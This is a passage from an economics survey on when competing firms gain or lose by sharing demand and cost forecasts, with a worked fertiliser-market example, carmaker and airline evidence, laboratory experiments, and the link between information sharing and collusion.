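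Amir, Jin and Troege, in *Robust results on the sharing of firm-specific information*, show that firms reveal information about individual firms when doing so raises total welfare and conceal it when it doesn't. The result holds for any distribution of shocks, for firms of unequal size, and for any mixture of substitutes and complements. Buyers can still lose, however, when sharing raises both profits and total welfare.

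This account of incentives relies on firms releasing true information. Dai and Merotto study firms that already know their own situation and report it to a mediator who cannot check. With private costs, the mediator cannot help. With private demand it sometimes can, but only if the weakest possible demand is far enough below the average. For two firms with no costs and r = ¼, the weakest possible demand has to be less than a fifth of the average.

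Information about product quality falls between information about demand and information about cost, because better quality both attracts buyers and costs more to produce. Suppose a fraction w of a quality difference shows up in demand and the rest in cost. With two firms and r = ¼, for any w between about 0.09 and 0.33, the firms would gain by committing in advance to share what they know, but could not rely on each other to report it truthfully afterwards.

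### What the rival learns

Raith (1996), the published version of the general model mentioned earlier, derives these cases from the two principles that explained why the fertiliser companies conceal their surveys, though economists long treated the cases as a list of exceptions. One of these principles changes with the kind of competition. Telling rivals about their own market hurts the disclosing firm if actions are strategic substitutes but helps it if they are complements.

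Under price competition, both effects of publishing a demand survey help firms, so they publish. Rivals can learn only about the company itself from its own cost, as from its own capacity, so by these principles publishing its cost should always be profitable.

What matters is therefore whether firms learn about their own margins from each other's forecasts, not whether the forecasts concern demand or cost. A forecast of next year's gas price, which both fertiliser plants will pay, is information about costs, but under quantity competition it has the same effects as a demand survey because each company learns about its own margin from the other's forecast. Conversely, a company that knows exactly how many orders its own brand will receive can gain by publishing that number, though it is information about demand. In Currarini and Feri's summary of Raith's results, disclosure is also a dominant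 strategy for any correlation between the firms' situations, provided that each firm already knows its own perfectly, which is why correlated gas costs left the signs unchanged above.

Raith's condition for pooling common forecasts is that g be less than 2/(n + 1). It guarantees a gain however accurate the forecasts are. For a given reliability, the exact limit is

g < 2 / (1 + √(n(1 + (n − 1)t))),

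which falls to Raith's value as t approaches 1. Both the condition for rising costs and the duopoly condition above are special cases of it.

Private costs under price competition don't fit these principles. In Currarini and Feri's version of the model, a firm's private information affects only the return on its own action. But a price-setting firm's cost also affects how much it gains when a rival raises its price, because each customer it wins from the rival earns it the price minus that cost. Dai and Merotto include a separate term for this effect, which is strong enough in their model to reverse the incentive to share.

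The principles cover disclosure to everyone, but smaller groups can behave differently. In *Bilateral Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, Currarini and Feri (2007) let pairs of firms agree to share exclusively and found that some sharing can survive in equilibrium. This can happen even among quantity-setters with identical products if the errors in the firms' forecasts are correlated, for example because they consulted the same analysts. By comparing forecasts, two firms then learn more about what the others have seen and will do, while the others learn nothing. The pair's gain is larger when more firms are left out.

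The table compares full disclosure by all firms with no disclosure, averaged over all years. "Private" information is independent across firms, and each firm knows its own exactly. The rows for price competition assume that the products are substitutes but not identical. The last column refers to disclosure that every rival can read.

| Competition and information | Profit | Consumer surplus | Welfare | Does a lone firm disclose? |
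|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities, common demand, identical products, constant cost | Falls | Rises | Rises | No |
| Quantities, common demand, rising cost | Rises if (1 + λ)² > n(1 + (n − 1)t) | Rises | Rises | No |
| Quantities, common demand, two different products | Rises if g < 2/(1 + √(2(1 + t))) | Rises | Rises | No |
| Quantities, private costs | Rises | Falls | Rises | Yes |
| Prices, common demand | Rises | Falls | Falls, unless the products are close substitutes | Yes |
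| Prices, private demand | Rises | Falls | Rises | Yes |
| Prices, private costs | Falls | Falls | Falls | No |

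## Can public disclosure lower welfare?

Under quantity competition, disclosure has raised total welfare in every case so far except Richter's example of firms that could cut output but not expand it. Those models allow negative prices, keep the number of firms fixed and give each firm its forecast for free. Disclosure can lower welfare if prices can't be negative or if firms have to pay for their forecasts.

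### When the price cannot fall below zero

In the standard model, firms that badly overestimate demand pay buyers to take their goods. Lagerlöf (2006) rules this out in *Insisting on a Non-Negative Price* by setting the price to zero if output exceeds what buyers would take for free. Demand is either a + Δ or a − Δ with equal probability, and each firm has the same unit cost. Lagerlöf compares firms that know nothing about this year's demand with firms that know it exactly.

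Suppose two fertiliser companies produce at almost no cost, and demand is 1.5 in a good year and 0.5 in a bad one. If neither knows which kind of year it is, each produces 0.5. In a bad year, one company's 0.5 alone drives the price to zero, so the other earns nothing whatever it does. Because they earn money only in good years, both produce as if the year were certain to be good. A forecast can therefore change their output only in bad years, when each cuts it to 0.167.

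| Year | Total output | Price | Consumer surplus | Joint profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 |
| Bad | 1 → 0.333 | 0 → 0.167 | 0.125 → 0.056 | 0 → 0.056 | 0.125 → 0.111 |
| Average | 1 → 0.667 | 0.25 → 0.333 | 0.313 → 0.278 | 0.250 → 0.278 | 0.563 → 0.556 |

The forecast lowers average output by a third, raises profits and lowers welfare. Because the price cannot fall below zero, a firm that overproduces in a bad year loses only its production costs. Uninformed firms therefore take more risk and produce more, which benefits buyers. Lagerlöf calls this extra output the "boldness effect". If the price could go negative, uninformed firms would produce only 0.333 each, and the same forecast would raise welfare from 0.444 to 0.556.

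A public forecast lowers welfare only when unit costs are very low. In this example, where buyers would pay at most 1 in an average year, the unit cost must be below about 0.016. By Lagerlöf's formulas, a forecast cannot lower welfare in a duopoly once the unit cost exceeds about 0.061, however much demand swings. The cost limit also falls quickly as firms are added. With swings of 0.5, it is 0.0036 for five firms and 0.001 for ten.

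Demand also has to swing widely. With two firms and negligible costs, the zero price matters only if demand moves at least 24 per cent either way, so the fertiliser market's typical swing of 20 per cent is too small. For swings between 24 and 28 per cent there are two equilibria, one with low output and one with high output, because high output by one firm makes high output profitable for the other. At 26 per cent, a perfect forecast raises welfare from 0.444 to 0.474 if the firms would otherwise have chosen low output, and lowers it from 0.490 to 0.474 if they would have chosen high output.

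In Lagerlöf's model, all firms have the same information, so it shows the effect of informing firms, not of making them share what they know. In 1998, David Malueg and Shunichi Tsutsui had already given numerical examples, with two firms and private signals, in which sharing raises profits and lowers welfare when prices can't be negative.

Publication can lower welfare in a similar example, where demand is 1.4 or 0.6, costs are negligible, and each company's survey correctly shows whether demand is strong or weak 90% of the time. In one equilibrium, both companies ignore their surveys and always produce 0.467. A company with a bad survey thinks that demand is probably weak, but it expects its rival to produce so much that there would be little profit to make in a weak market. It therefore chooses its output for the small chance that demand is strong. If the ministry publishes the surveys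 and both are bad, the companies are almost certain that demand is weak, and each cuts its output to 0.203. Publication lowers average welfare from 0.526 to 0.516. In another equilibrium, however, the companies act on their private surveys, and publication raises average welfare from 0.509 to 0.516.

The exception is therefore narrow, since it requires few firms, nearly free production and large swings in demand. It may extend somewhat beyond cases where the price falls to zero. If selling also costs money, for transport for example, firms stop selling before the price reaches zero, and Lagerlöf expects the same results there. Lagerlöf also thinks the underlying cause is an expected demand curve that flattens as output grows, which could happen for other reasons.

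Malueg and Tsutsui (1998) showed in *Distributional assumptions in the theory of oligopoly information exchange* that sharing can be profitable when pooling makes forecasts much more accurate, even with identical products and constant unit costs. The standard model severely limits how much pooling can improve accuracy. An extreme case outside that model would be two surveys that reveal nothing about demand separately but reveal it together, for example if demand is strong when they agree and weak when they disagree. Publishing both surveys would then raise welfare and both companies' profits.

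### When an outsider may enter

Disclosure also informs firms that are not yet in the market. *Competitive Effects of Disclosure in a Strategic Entry Model* (2000) studies a market where incumbents disclose their costs and an outsider, which need not disclose its own, considers entering. More disclosure lowers the incumbents' expected output. It usually raises their expected profits and lowers expected consumer surplus.

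Adding an outsider to the earlier example with private costs shows how disclosure can lower welfare. Each of two companies has a unit cost 0.1 above or below normal. The outsider has a normal unit cost but must build a plant before it can produce. Only the outsider knows what the plant will cost, and any amount from 0 to 0.125 is equally likely.

If the incumbents' costs stay private, the outsider expects to earn 0.0625 before paying for the plant, so it enters half the time. If their costs are public, it expects 0.09 when both incumbents have high costs and enters 72 per cent of the time. When both have low costs, it expects 0.04 and enters 32 per cent of the time. Disclosure thus makes entry more likely when both incumbents have high costs, which is also when they give up the most output to an entrant.

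Each incumbent's expected output falls from 0.2917 to 0.2892, but their joint profit rises from 0.1786 to 0.1839 because disclosure still moves production to the company with lower costs. Consumer surplus falls from 0.2542 to 0.2539. Without the outsider, it would have fallen about four times as much, so the threat of entry reduces buyers' loss in this example. Total welfare, including the outsider's profit, rises by 0.007.

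The entry model therefore adds little to the case against publishing demand forecasts. It is about disclosing costs, which hurts buyers even when no firm can enter. Publishing a demand survey would instead attract entrants when demand is strong, which is when their output would help buyers most.

### When firms have to pay for their forecasts

Publication reduces a firm's return on a forecast because its rivals use the forecast too. Suppose each fertiliser company can buy a survey with a reliability of ½, and let u be 1 as before. In the earlier example, company A earned 0.0800 from its own survey when company B also had one and both surveys stayed private. If the ministry publishes every survey and both companies buy one, A earns 0.0741. It would earn 0.0556 of that by reading B's survey alone, so its own adds only 0.0185.

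The number of surveys the companies buy depends on the price. The table compares a market where surveys stay private with one where the ministry publishes them.

| Cost of a survey | Surveys bought | Welfare after survey costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 → 2 | 0.260 → 0.276 |
| 0.03 | 2 → 1 | 0.220 → 0.192 |
| 0.07 | 2 → 0 | 0.140 → 0 |
| 0.10 | 1 → 0 | 0.088 → 0 |

Publication lowers welfare whenever a survey costs between 0.0185 and 0.125. In the fertiliser market with u = 0.04, that is about 0.65 to 4.4 per cent of a company's profit, which is not unusual for market research. This limits the general result much more seriously than negative prices do, because it requires no extreme costs or demand.

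The example exaggerates the effect by making the firms choose between one fixed survey and none. In Miwa's *Welfare Effects of Endogenous Information Acquisition and Disclosure in Duopoly Markets* (2016), firms can choose any accuracy, and more accurate forecasts cost more. Each firm also studies a separate part of demand, so neither can use its rival's forecast in place of its own. Publication still weakens the incentive to gather information. If the products are almost identical, publication cuts the return from a quarter to a ninth of the variance the forecast explains, as it does in Yang's model.

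In Miwa's model, a forecast of reliability η costs kη/(1 − η) when each part of demand has a variance of 1. With k = 0.04 and nearly identical products, mandatory disclosure leads both firms to cut the reliability of their forecasts from 0.6 to 0.4. Consumer surplus rises from 0.150 to 0.178, but joint profit falls from 0.180 to 0.124 and welfare from 0.330 to 0.302. If the firms had kept reliability at 0.6, welfare would have risen to 0.413. Disclosure lowers welfare once k exceeds about 0.028, and it also lowers consumer surplus once k exceeds about 0.054. At k = 0.25, firms stop gathering information even if they can keep it private.

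When firms study their own costs, disclosure instead makes them gather more information, according to a result by Juan-José Ganuza and Jos Jansen that Miwa reports. This fits the earlier finding that firms competing on quantity gain by revealing their costs. Firms may also change what they study. In *Competitive intelligence and disclosure*, Bagnoli and Watts (2015) found that each firm looks for information useful only to itself if such information costs no more than any other kind.

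### Do firms gather too much information to begin with?

Less research is not a loss if firms were already doing too much of it. In *Cournot competition and the social value of information*, Myatt and Wallace (2015) model firms that sell different products and receive several signals about demand, some more closely correlated across firms than others. They conclude that these firms acquire too much new information but use it too little.

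Publication would seem to help with both problems, since it discourages research and makes total output respond more to what firms know. But it also makes every signal common to all firms. Myatt and Wallace also find that firms rely too much on the signals they have most in common, at least from the industry's point of view, and that welfare would rise if they shifted their attention to more private ones.

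In the standard model, whether firms do too much research depends on the number of firms, n, and the reliability of their surveys, t. If surveys stay private, a slightly better survey earns a firm more than it adds to welfare when (n − 1)t is above 2, and less when it is below 2. This follows from comparing a firm's marginal return with the change in the welfare formula given earlier. Two or three firms always gather too little information, because (n − 1)t is then below 2. Five firms gather too much if t is above ½.

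The two fertiliser companies therefore do too little research even before the ministry intervenes, and publication reduces it further. In a larger industry with good surveys, some of the research that publication discourages costs more than it is worth.

### When the forecast comes from outside the industry

The ministry could instead commission its own demand forecast and leave the companies' surveys private. This affects profits and incentives differently from releasing the surveys.

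In the standard model, an outside forecast raises profits when there are two firms but can lower them when there are three or more. A slightly more accurate outside forecast lowers the industry's profit if the reliability of the firms' own surveys, t, is above 2/(n(n − 1)), which is ⅓ for three firms and 0.1 for five. Here t measures how well a survey explains whatever the outside forecast leaves uncertain, so it falls as that forecast improves. The table shows the case of five firms with u = 1, whose surveys have a reliability of ½ when there is no outside forecast.

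| Reliability of the outside forecast | Industry profit | Consumer surplus | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 0.156 | 0.234 | 0.391 |
| 0.50 | 0.144 | 0.261 | 0.406 |
| 0.89 | 0.133 | 0.315 | 0.448 |
| 1 (perfect) | 0.139 | 0.347 | 0.486 |

Profit falls at first because the forecast gives all five firms the same reason to expand, so their outputs move together more. As the forecast approaches perfection, the firms' own surveys hardly matter, and better information about demand raises profit again. The firms still earn less with a perfect forecast than with none, but they would earn even less, 0.116, if the ministry published their own surveys.

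Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris found the same conflict in 2013 in a market of very many small firms with rising costs. According to Ui (2022), in *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information*, a more accurate public forecast can lower total profit in such a market only if the price falls with output more than half as fast as marginal cost rises. Firms with accurate private information may then prefer no public forecast.

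These results assume that a public forecast doesn't change the firms' own information. When firms pay for that information, a public forecast leaves less for them to find out, so they buy less, which economists call crowding out. Publishing firms' own forecasts reduces their information buying more, because a firm then loses the sole use of whatever it discovers.

In Ui's model, a policymaker chooses the precision of the public forecast, and firms then choose how much private precision to buy before setting their outputs. Precision is the inverse of the variance of a forecast's error. If each unit of private precision costs the same, and the price falls with output twice as fast as marginal cost rises, an extra unit of public precision reduces private precision by only a third of a unit, so firms know more and spend less on research.

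Savings on research can turn a loss of profit into a gain. If each unit of private precision costs the same, a better public forecast always raises profit net of research costs. If each extra unit costs more than the last, firms save less and profit can still fall, but this requires steeper demand than when firms' information is fixed. For example, when the cost of research rises with the square of precision, demand has to be three times as steep. *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* lets firms choose both the kind of signal they buy and its precision. In that model, a better public forecast always raises total profit in a Cournot market.

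In Ui's Cournot example, the firms' profit is highest with either a perfect public forecast or none, never with one of intermediate precision. A policymaker who doesn't know the firms' research costs and wants to protect total profit in the worst case should make the forecast as precise as possible.

These findings concern profits, but Ui's general condition can also be applied to welfare, defined as consumer surplus plus profits minus the cost of research. In the Cournot model the condition then always holds, so a more precise public forecast raises welfare for every convex research cost (one where each unit of precision costs at least as much as the last), even though firms do less research of their own and may earn lower profits.

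### When buyers disagree

Consumer surplus can rise even when many buyers lose. *Majoritarian Preference, Utilitarian Welfare and Public Information in Cournot Oligopoly* (Roy, Silvers and Sun, 2019) studies firms that share an uncertain unit cost and see only a public forecast of it. Consumers value the good differently, and each buys at most one unit.

A more precise forecast makes the price vary more, since firms produce more when they expect low costs and less when they expect high ones. Buyers who value the product highly buy it at any likely price, so they care only about the average price. Others buy only when the price is low, so they benefit when it varies more.

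With a straight demand curve, the average price doesn't depend on the forecast, so no buyer loses on average. With some curved demand curves, a forecast raises the average price. Suppose the price of fertiliser is 1 − Q − Q², where Q is total output, and two companies make it at a unit cost of either 0 or 0.4, equally likely, depending on the price of gas. Without a forecast, fertiliser sells for 0.5099. With a perfect forecast, it sells for 0.394 or 0.628, which averages 0.5107.

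Farmers who value a tonne at more than about 0.626 are worse off with the forecast, by at most 0.0008 each. Those who value it between 0.394 and 0.626 are better off, some by more than 0.05. Consumer surplus rises from 0.096 to 0.100. But the farmers who lose outnumber those who gain by more than two to one, so a majority would vote against the forecast.

Roy and colleagues prove that some level of precision always wins or ties such a vote against every other level. If the curvature of demand changes steadily in one direction as output grows, the winner is either a perfect forecast or no forecast. They also show that a more precise forecast can lower consumer surplus or profits, depending on the demand curve, but never both.

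## What do data and experiments show?

The gains and losses described in the earlier sections are predictions from models. To test them, economists need a market in which firms publish forecasts, and a way to distinguish news about the whole market from news about one firm. The American car industry provides both because its manufacturers announced their production plans in a trade journal for decades, and their strikes were also public.

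### Carmakers' production plans

Doyle and Snyder (1999), in *Information Sharing and Competition in the Motor Vehicle Industry*, studied General Motors (GM), Ford, Chrysler and the much smaller American Motors (AMC) from 1965 to 1995. Throughout that period, *Ward's Automotive Reports* printed how many cars each company planned to make in each month, up to six months ahead, and then published revisions. All the companies' plans appeared in the same issue. Doyle and Snyder compared nearly 7,000 plans with actual output. The plans were rough and usually too high. On average, output fell short by about 9 per cent for plans announced at least 70 days before the end of the month, and by about 2 per cent for those announced in the last 25 days.

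Suppose Ford raises its production plan for June. If Ford has heard that demand will be strong, GM should raise its plan too, but if Ford's costs have fallen, GM should expect more competition from Ford and cut back. Doyle and Snyder derived these opposite predictions from Li's models of common demand and private costs. They then estimated how each company's next plan depended on its own last plan and its rivals' last plans, holding all earlier plans fixed to isolate what was new in a rival's announcement.

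The table gives the number of cars a company added for every 1,000 that a rival had added to its plan. The last column relates actual output to plans published about a month ahead. An asterisk marks estimates statistically significant at the 10 per cent level.

| Who responds to whom | First revision | Later revisions | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM to Ford | 134* | 319* | 82 |
| Ford to GM | 16 | 46* | 83* |
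| Ford to Chrysler | 73* | 113* | 149 |
| Chrysler to Ford | 40* | 166* | 197* |
| GM to Chrysler | −4 | −48 | 81 |
| Chrysler to GM | −1 | 18 | −7 |

Every significant estimate is positive, as expected if the plans contained information about shared demand. The responses are modest. If Ford raised its plan by 10 per cent, GM raised its own by about 0.6 per cent at the first revision and 1.5 per cent at later ones. GM and Chrysler hardly responded to each other. Doyle and Snyder suggest that Chrysler's cars may have been closer to Ford's than to GM's.

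Strikes had the opposite effect. From a strike at Ford, GM learns that Ford will make fewer cars, but nothing about how many cars people want. If Ford lost 100,000 cars to a strike in a month, GM made an estimated 33,000 more. Ford and AMC also made more when GM was on strike. In the earlier model, a producer with wind also produces more when it learns that its rival has no wind. The contrast between strikes and plans is the best evidence that the plans were mostly about demand.

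The estimated responses are weaker evidence that the companies learned from each other's plans. If GM learns from its own research in April what Ford learned from its research in March, GM's plans will rise after Ford's, and the estimates will show a response even if nobody at GM reads the journal. Doyle and Snyder thought it unlikely that one company always got the news first, because the responses ran in both directions. But each company could have been first with different news.

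Interviews make it likely that the companies read the plans. Caruana and Einav (2008), in *Production targets*, studied the same announcements and spoke to people in the industry. A former executive at one of the three big carmakers told them that the company always looked at its competitors' figures to get a feel for the market. An economist at a car research centre said that executives know their stated goals affect their rivals' goals. Caruana and Einav began each interview by describing their paper, which treats the plans as strategic, and this may have biased the answers toward that view.

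These findings support one step in the argument that publication raises welfare. In the standard model, buyers gain because firms that share good news about demand all expand together, and the carmakers' plans did move together. But a cartel that pooled its members' forecasts would also plan more cars for good years, and Doyle and Snyder accept that their results cannot rule out collusion. They think it unlikely that GM led the others, since GM responded to Ford as much as Ford did to GM. GM also did not seem to use high plans to warn smaller rivals, because those rivals never cut their own plans in response. Doyle and Snyder did not estimate prices, profits or consumer surplus, and their data include no period when the companies kept their plans private.

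### Why would carmakers publish?

In the standard model, firms lose by sharing forecasts of common demand, yet the carmakers did so voluntarily. Doyle and Snyder acknowledge this mismatch and point to exceptions to the model's result, such as price competition and rising costs. A former executive interviewed by Caruana and Einav said that suppliers and dealers were the main users of the plans, because they had to prepare for the output the company announced. Publishing for suppliers can be profitable even when it also informs rivals, as with Boeing's forecasts.

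Bertomeu, Evans and colleagues offer tacit collusion as another explanation in *Tacit Collusion and Voluntary Disclosure* (2021). Firms that tacitly collude hold back output without an explicit agreement, because each expects the others to retaliate if it expands. Collusion is easier to sustain when demand is weak, because a firm then gains less by expanding, and when firms care about future profits, which retaliation would reduce. In their model, colluding firms share information when demand is low and when they look further ahead.

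Bertomeu and colleagues studied 31 years of monthly forecasts from GM, Ford and Chrysler. When expected demand was high, the companies published forecasts less often, less far ahead and less accurately. They also published less often and less far ahead when they focused more on short-term profit. The researchers conclude that the carmakers used their forecasts to collude.

Weak demand could also encourage publication even if firms are not colluding. Quantity-setting firms that decide whether to share after seeing their forecasts prefer to reveal weak demand and hide strong demand, so competing carmakers would also share less in good years. The link between publication and long-term profit is harder to explain this way, so it is better evidence for collusion than the link with weak demand.

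Caruana and Einav have a third explanation, which does not depend on private forecasts. Changing a production plan is expensive because suppliers have to hire workers, add shifts or leave equipment idle, so a published plan partly commits a company. Each company therefore has a reason to announce a high figure early to discourage its rivals. In the model, plans rise at first and then fall back, but final output is higher than if the companies had chosen quantities once. The carmakers' plans followed this pattern, peaking two to three months before production. If high plans worked as commitments, rivals should have cut their own, but Doyle and Snyder found that they raised them. News about demand may have had a larger effect than commitment.

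In the standard model of shared forecasts, publication leaves average output unchanged. Publication lowers average output if the plans support collusion and raises it if they act as commitments. Comparing output with and without publication would therefore help to separate these explanations, but *Ward's* published the plans throughout the period. In 1992 the industry stopped exchanging ten-day sales figures. Doyle and Snyder mention this change but do not estimate its effect. They note a theoretical result that less frequent exchange can make collusion easier, so the change could have raised or lowered output.

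### Two airlines at one airport

Economists have to combine data with a model of competition to estimate gains and losses in money. Armantier and Richard (2003), in *Exchanges of Cost Information in the Airline Industry*, did this for American Airlines and United Airlines at Chicago's O'Hare airport. In their model, each airline knows its own marginal cost on a route but not its rival's, and decides whether to serve the route and how much to supply. Armantier and Richard estimated the model from the airlines' actual decisions, then simulated what would happen if the airlines agreed to exchange cost information.

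The airlines would gain, and consumers would lose a moderate amount. Both effects are in the direction that the theory of private costs predicts. In the earlier example with two firms, identical products and independent costs, buyers lose about 23 pence for every pound the firms gain.

The study compares effects on both firms and buyers, which the work on carmakers does not. But the agreement is hypothetical, and the results depend on the model. For example, consumers would lose more if the airlines also used the exchange to collude. Because the study concerns costs, it does not test the claims about publishing demand forecasts.

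### Laboratory markets

In a laboratory, researchers can set demand and costs, and they know exactly what information each participant had when deciding whether to disclose it. *Voluntary Disclosure under Imperfect Competition* (Ackert, Church and Sankar, 1998) reports an experiment in which 96 paid students acted as competing producers for 16 rounds. In each pair, a "manager" might learn the cost of production, which was 2, 4 or 6 with equal probability, and could reveal it or say nothing. Both players then chose their output, and the price was 20 minus their total output.

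In half of the sessions, both players had the same cost. News of a low shared cost is like news of strong demand. In theory, if a rival isn't sure that a manager is informed, the manager should hide a cost of 2 and reveal 4 or 6. On average, managers revealed a cost of 2 in 33 per cent of cases, 4 in 57 per cent and 6 in 81 per cent. When they revealed 6, their rivals cut output by about 0.5 units compared with rounds when managers said nothing. The model implies a cut of about 1 to 1.3 units, so the actual cut was about half the predicted size or less.

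In other respects the students did not follow the theory. When everyone knew that the manager was informed, unravelling should have led managers to reveal every cost, but they revealed only 38 per cent. In the sessions where the manager's cost was separate from the rival's, managers should have revealed costs of 2 and 4 and hidden a cost of 6. They revealed all three about equally often, and rivals did not change their output significantly in response.

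Jansen and Pollak tested their model of selective disclosure on 210 students in Cologne, with 30 in each of seven versions of the market. Demand was either low (240) or high (300). Each student played 20 rounds with full information and then 50 rounds in which a student who learned demand could reveal it. The software kept changing who was paired with whom, to prevent collusion. The table compares the theory's predictions with how often informed students revealed each level of demand in the 50 rounds.

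| Market | Predicted to reveal | Revealed low demand | Revealed high demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities, identical products, one firm can be informed | Low only | 98% | 46% |
| Quantities, identical products, both usually informed | Low only | 86% | 56% |
| Quantities, different products, one firm can be informed | Low only | 82% | 14% |
| Quantities, low demand likely, firm rarely informed | High only | 94% | 37% |
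| Prices, one firm can be informed | High only | 39% | 95% |
| Prices, both usually informed | High only | 42% | 85% |

Students who set quantities mostly revealed low demand, while students who set prices mostly revealed high demand. This supports the theory that the kind of competition changes what firms want to disclose. But the students also revealed much that they should have hidden. Before a final round, they had to choose a rule for what they would reveal. Of the 90 who did so in the first three markets in the table and a similar one, 42 chose to reveal only low demand, as predicted, 39 chose to reveal everything, and seven chose to reveal nothing.

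Some of these mistakes reduce profit very little. Solving Jansen and Pollak's equilibrium conditions with their numbers shows that in the second market in the table, where both firms usually know demand, hiding high demand raises a firm's expected profit by only 0.2 per cent, whereas revealing low demand raises it by about 2 per cent. It is not surprising that students made the right choice more often when demand was low. Low stakes can't explain all the mistakes, though. With different products, hiding high demand raises profit by only about 0.9 per cent, yet nearly all the students hid it.

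The theory clearly fails in the fourth row of the table, the special case described earlier in which a firm should reveal high demand. Only 2 of 15 students in this role chose that rule for the final round, and 10 chose the opposite. Jansen and Pollak conclude that students understood that disclosure informs a rival about the market, but not that it also reveals their own plans. Ackert and colleagues' results for separate costs fit this conclusion. The misunderstanding matters for wind producers, whose only incentive to reveal their availability is that doing so informs a rival about their own output.

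Students' output choices were closer to the theory's predictions than their disclosure choices were. With full information, each student should have produced 80 when demand was low and 100 when it was high. In the first 20 rounds of three versions with identical products, students produced about 86 and 109 on average. By the later rounds of the market where both students were usually informed, these averages had fallen to 82 and 102. But students who hid news of high demand produced 108 on average, above the predicted 100.1.

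These experiments don't test the standard result that firms conceal demand forecasts if they must commit in advance. In most rounds, students decided whether to share their information after seeing it. In the final round, each student chose a disclosure rule beforehand, but the rival saw only the resulting message, so students still did best by revealing only the news that helped them.

### Sharing past output

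Firms can also share what they have already produced. In Kopányi and Kopányi-Peuker (2015), *Endogenous information disclosure in experimental oligopolies*, students acted as firms. At first they chose only their output, and the researchers decided what they learned about one another. Later, they could also choose whether to share their own past output. Those who shared produced significantly less than those who did not, which suggests that they were inviting others to collude. Students who chose to keep their output secret produced more than students did when sharing was impossible.

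In these experiments, average total output did not differ between markets with different information rules, but collusion was more common when students voluntarily shared firm-level figures. The choice to share seems to matter as well as the information itself. If a ministry published every firm's figures, no firm could show goodwill by volunteering them.

Other experiments suggest that collusion depends heavily on whether firms can talk. In *Firm-specific information and explicit collusion in experimental oligopolies* (Gomez-Martinez, Onderstal and Sonnemans, 2016), markets became very competitive when participants could see each firm's results but could not communicate. When they could communicate, the same information made markets less competitive and cartels more stable. *Communication and Market Sharing* (Freitag, Roux and Thöni, 2020) found that prices rose only slightly when firms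 could exchange verifiable information about past conduct, and rose more when they could make non-binding statements about the future. A published production plan is closer to such a statement than a demand survey is, because it describes what the firm intends to do.

### Changes in the law and in ownership

A good test of compulsory publication would be a rule that forced some producers to reveal their forecasts and exempted similar ones. None of the studies described here examines such a rule. The European requirement to publish wind forecasts comes close, but the work on it described earlier is a simulation.

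The closest natural experiment concerns voluntary disclosure. In *Corporate Disclosure as a Tacit Coordination Mechanism*, Bourveau, She and Žaldokas studied listed American firms from 1994 to 2012, when tougher cartel enforcement made secret price-fixing riskier in some industries than in others. They argue that some firms began signalling through their public financial reports instead. Firms in the affected industries gave more detail about their customers, contracts and products, but became vaguer about their competitors. The extra disclosure was associated with higher future profitability.

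The standard model predicts the opposite for demand forecasts. But the firms in the study chose what to publish, presumably to suit themselves, so their profitable disclosures are weak evidence of what a firm would lose if it had to disclose a demand forecast. They also published much besides forecasts.

Pawliczek, Skinner and Zechman (2019), in *Facilitating Tacit Collusion through Voluntary Disclosure*, found that firms disclosed more when their competitors had some of the same shareholders. Shared shareholders give firms less reason to compete. The link was stronger when there were more trade association events, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's summary, and weaker when the firms shared more directors, perhaps because directors could pass on information privately. The disclosures studied were mainly managers' published forecasts, and the study does not show how those forecasts affected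 prices.

Two older studies that Doyle and Snyder describe come closer to measuring effects on a market. Alexander (1988) found that price-cost margins did not change measurably when lumber firms formed an association that the Supreme Court later declared illegal. This fits the prediction that pooling forecasts does not change the average price, but it would also fit an association that had no effect at all. Christensen and Caves (1997) studied plans for new pulp and paper mills. In competitive parts of the market, a firm was more likely to abandon a project if a rival later announced one, as the theory of strategic substitutes would suggest, but in concentrated parts it was less likely to do so.

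### The missing measurement

Some evidence supports several predictions about behaviour. Firms' plans rise together on news about demand, rivals expand when a competitor can't produce, and people in experiments choose to reveal different news when they compete on price. The airline estimates, which rely on a simulation, are consistent with the theory that firms gain and buyers lose from sharing private costs. None of these studies directly measures a market in which publishing demand forecasts raised welfare and lowered profits. Such measurements seem to be rare or absent, and the central result of this literature remains theoretical.

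One reason may be that the effects are small. In the fertiliser example, publication lowers each company's expected profit by 0.2 per cent, but the company's profit typically varies by almost half from one year to the next. A simple comparison of profits before and after publication would need hundreds of thousands of years of data to detect the loss.

The effect on output is much easier to see. When the ministry publishes the surveys, the correlation between the two companies' outputs rises from ½ to 1, a change that would be detectable in a few dozen years of data. An economist could measure it and then use a model to estimate profits and consumer surplus, much as Armantier and Richard did for airline costs. Losses would also be easier to detect where one firm has much better forecasts than another. In the earlier example with one careful survey and one cheap one, the company with the careful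 survey would lose nearly 3 per cent of its profit at the same level of demand uncertainty.

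## If competing firms share forecasts, is that a sign of collusion?

Suppose the ministry publishes nothing, but an inspector discovers that the two fertiliser companies have been sending each other their surveys for years. In the standard model, both would earn more by keeping their surveys private, so Clarke argued in 1983 that firms that share such information are probably also agreeing on how much to produce.

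### From sharing to collusion

The argument starts with two problems that pooling forecasts eases for a cartel. Members with different forecasts will disagree about how far to cut output, for example if one expects demand to fall by 5 per cent and another expects it to rise by 20 per cent. And when nobody is sure how strong demand was, a member that secretly sells more than its share can blame the low price on a weak market.

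Clarke found that competing firms never all gain by pooling demand forecasts, but their joint profit always rises if they pool them and then produce what a monopolist would. Clarke concluded that if every firm in an industry shares its forecasts without payment, the firms must be restricting output together, so a trade association that pools forecasts is "prima facie evidence" of illegal cooperation.

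The table gives expected values for the fertiliser market, where demand typically differs from its normal level by 0.2.

| Arrangement | Joint profit | Consumer surplus | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private surveys, competition | 0.2286 | 0.2270 | 0.4556 |
| Shared surveys, competition | 0.2281 | 0.2281 | 0.4563 |
| Shared surveys, cartel | 0.2567 | 0.1283 | 0.3850 |

Sharing alone barely affects the companies' profit, but sharing and colluding together raise it by 12 per cent. Society does best when the companies share and still compete, and worst when they share and collude. Clarke thought this left competition authorities with a dilemma. They can encourage sharing and fight collusion harder or, if they doubt they can stop collusion, ban sharing and accept the outcome in the first row.

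Sharing forecasts raises welfare by 0.0007 if the firms keep competing, but lowers it by 0.071 if it leads them to form a cartel. Sharing therefore raises expected welfare only if it adds less than about 0.9 percentage points to the probability of a cartel. If demand varies twice as widely, the limit rises to about 3.4 points.

### Competitors who share anyway

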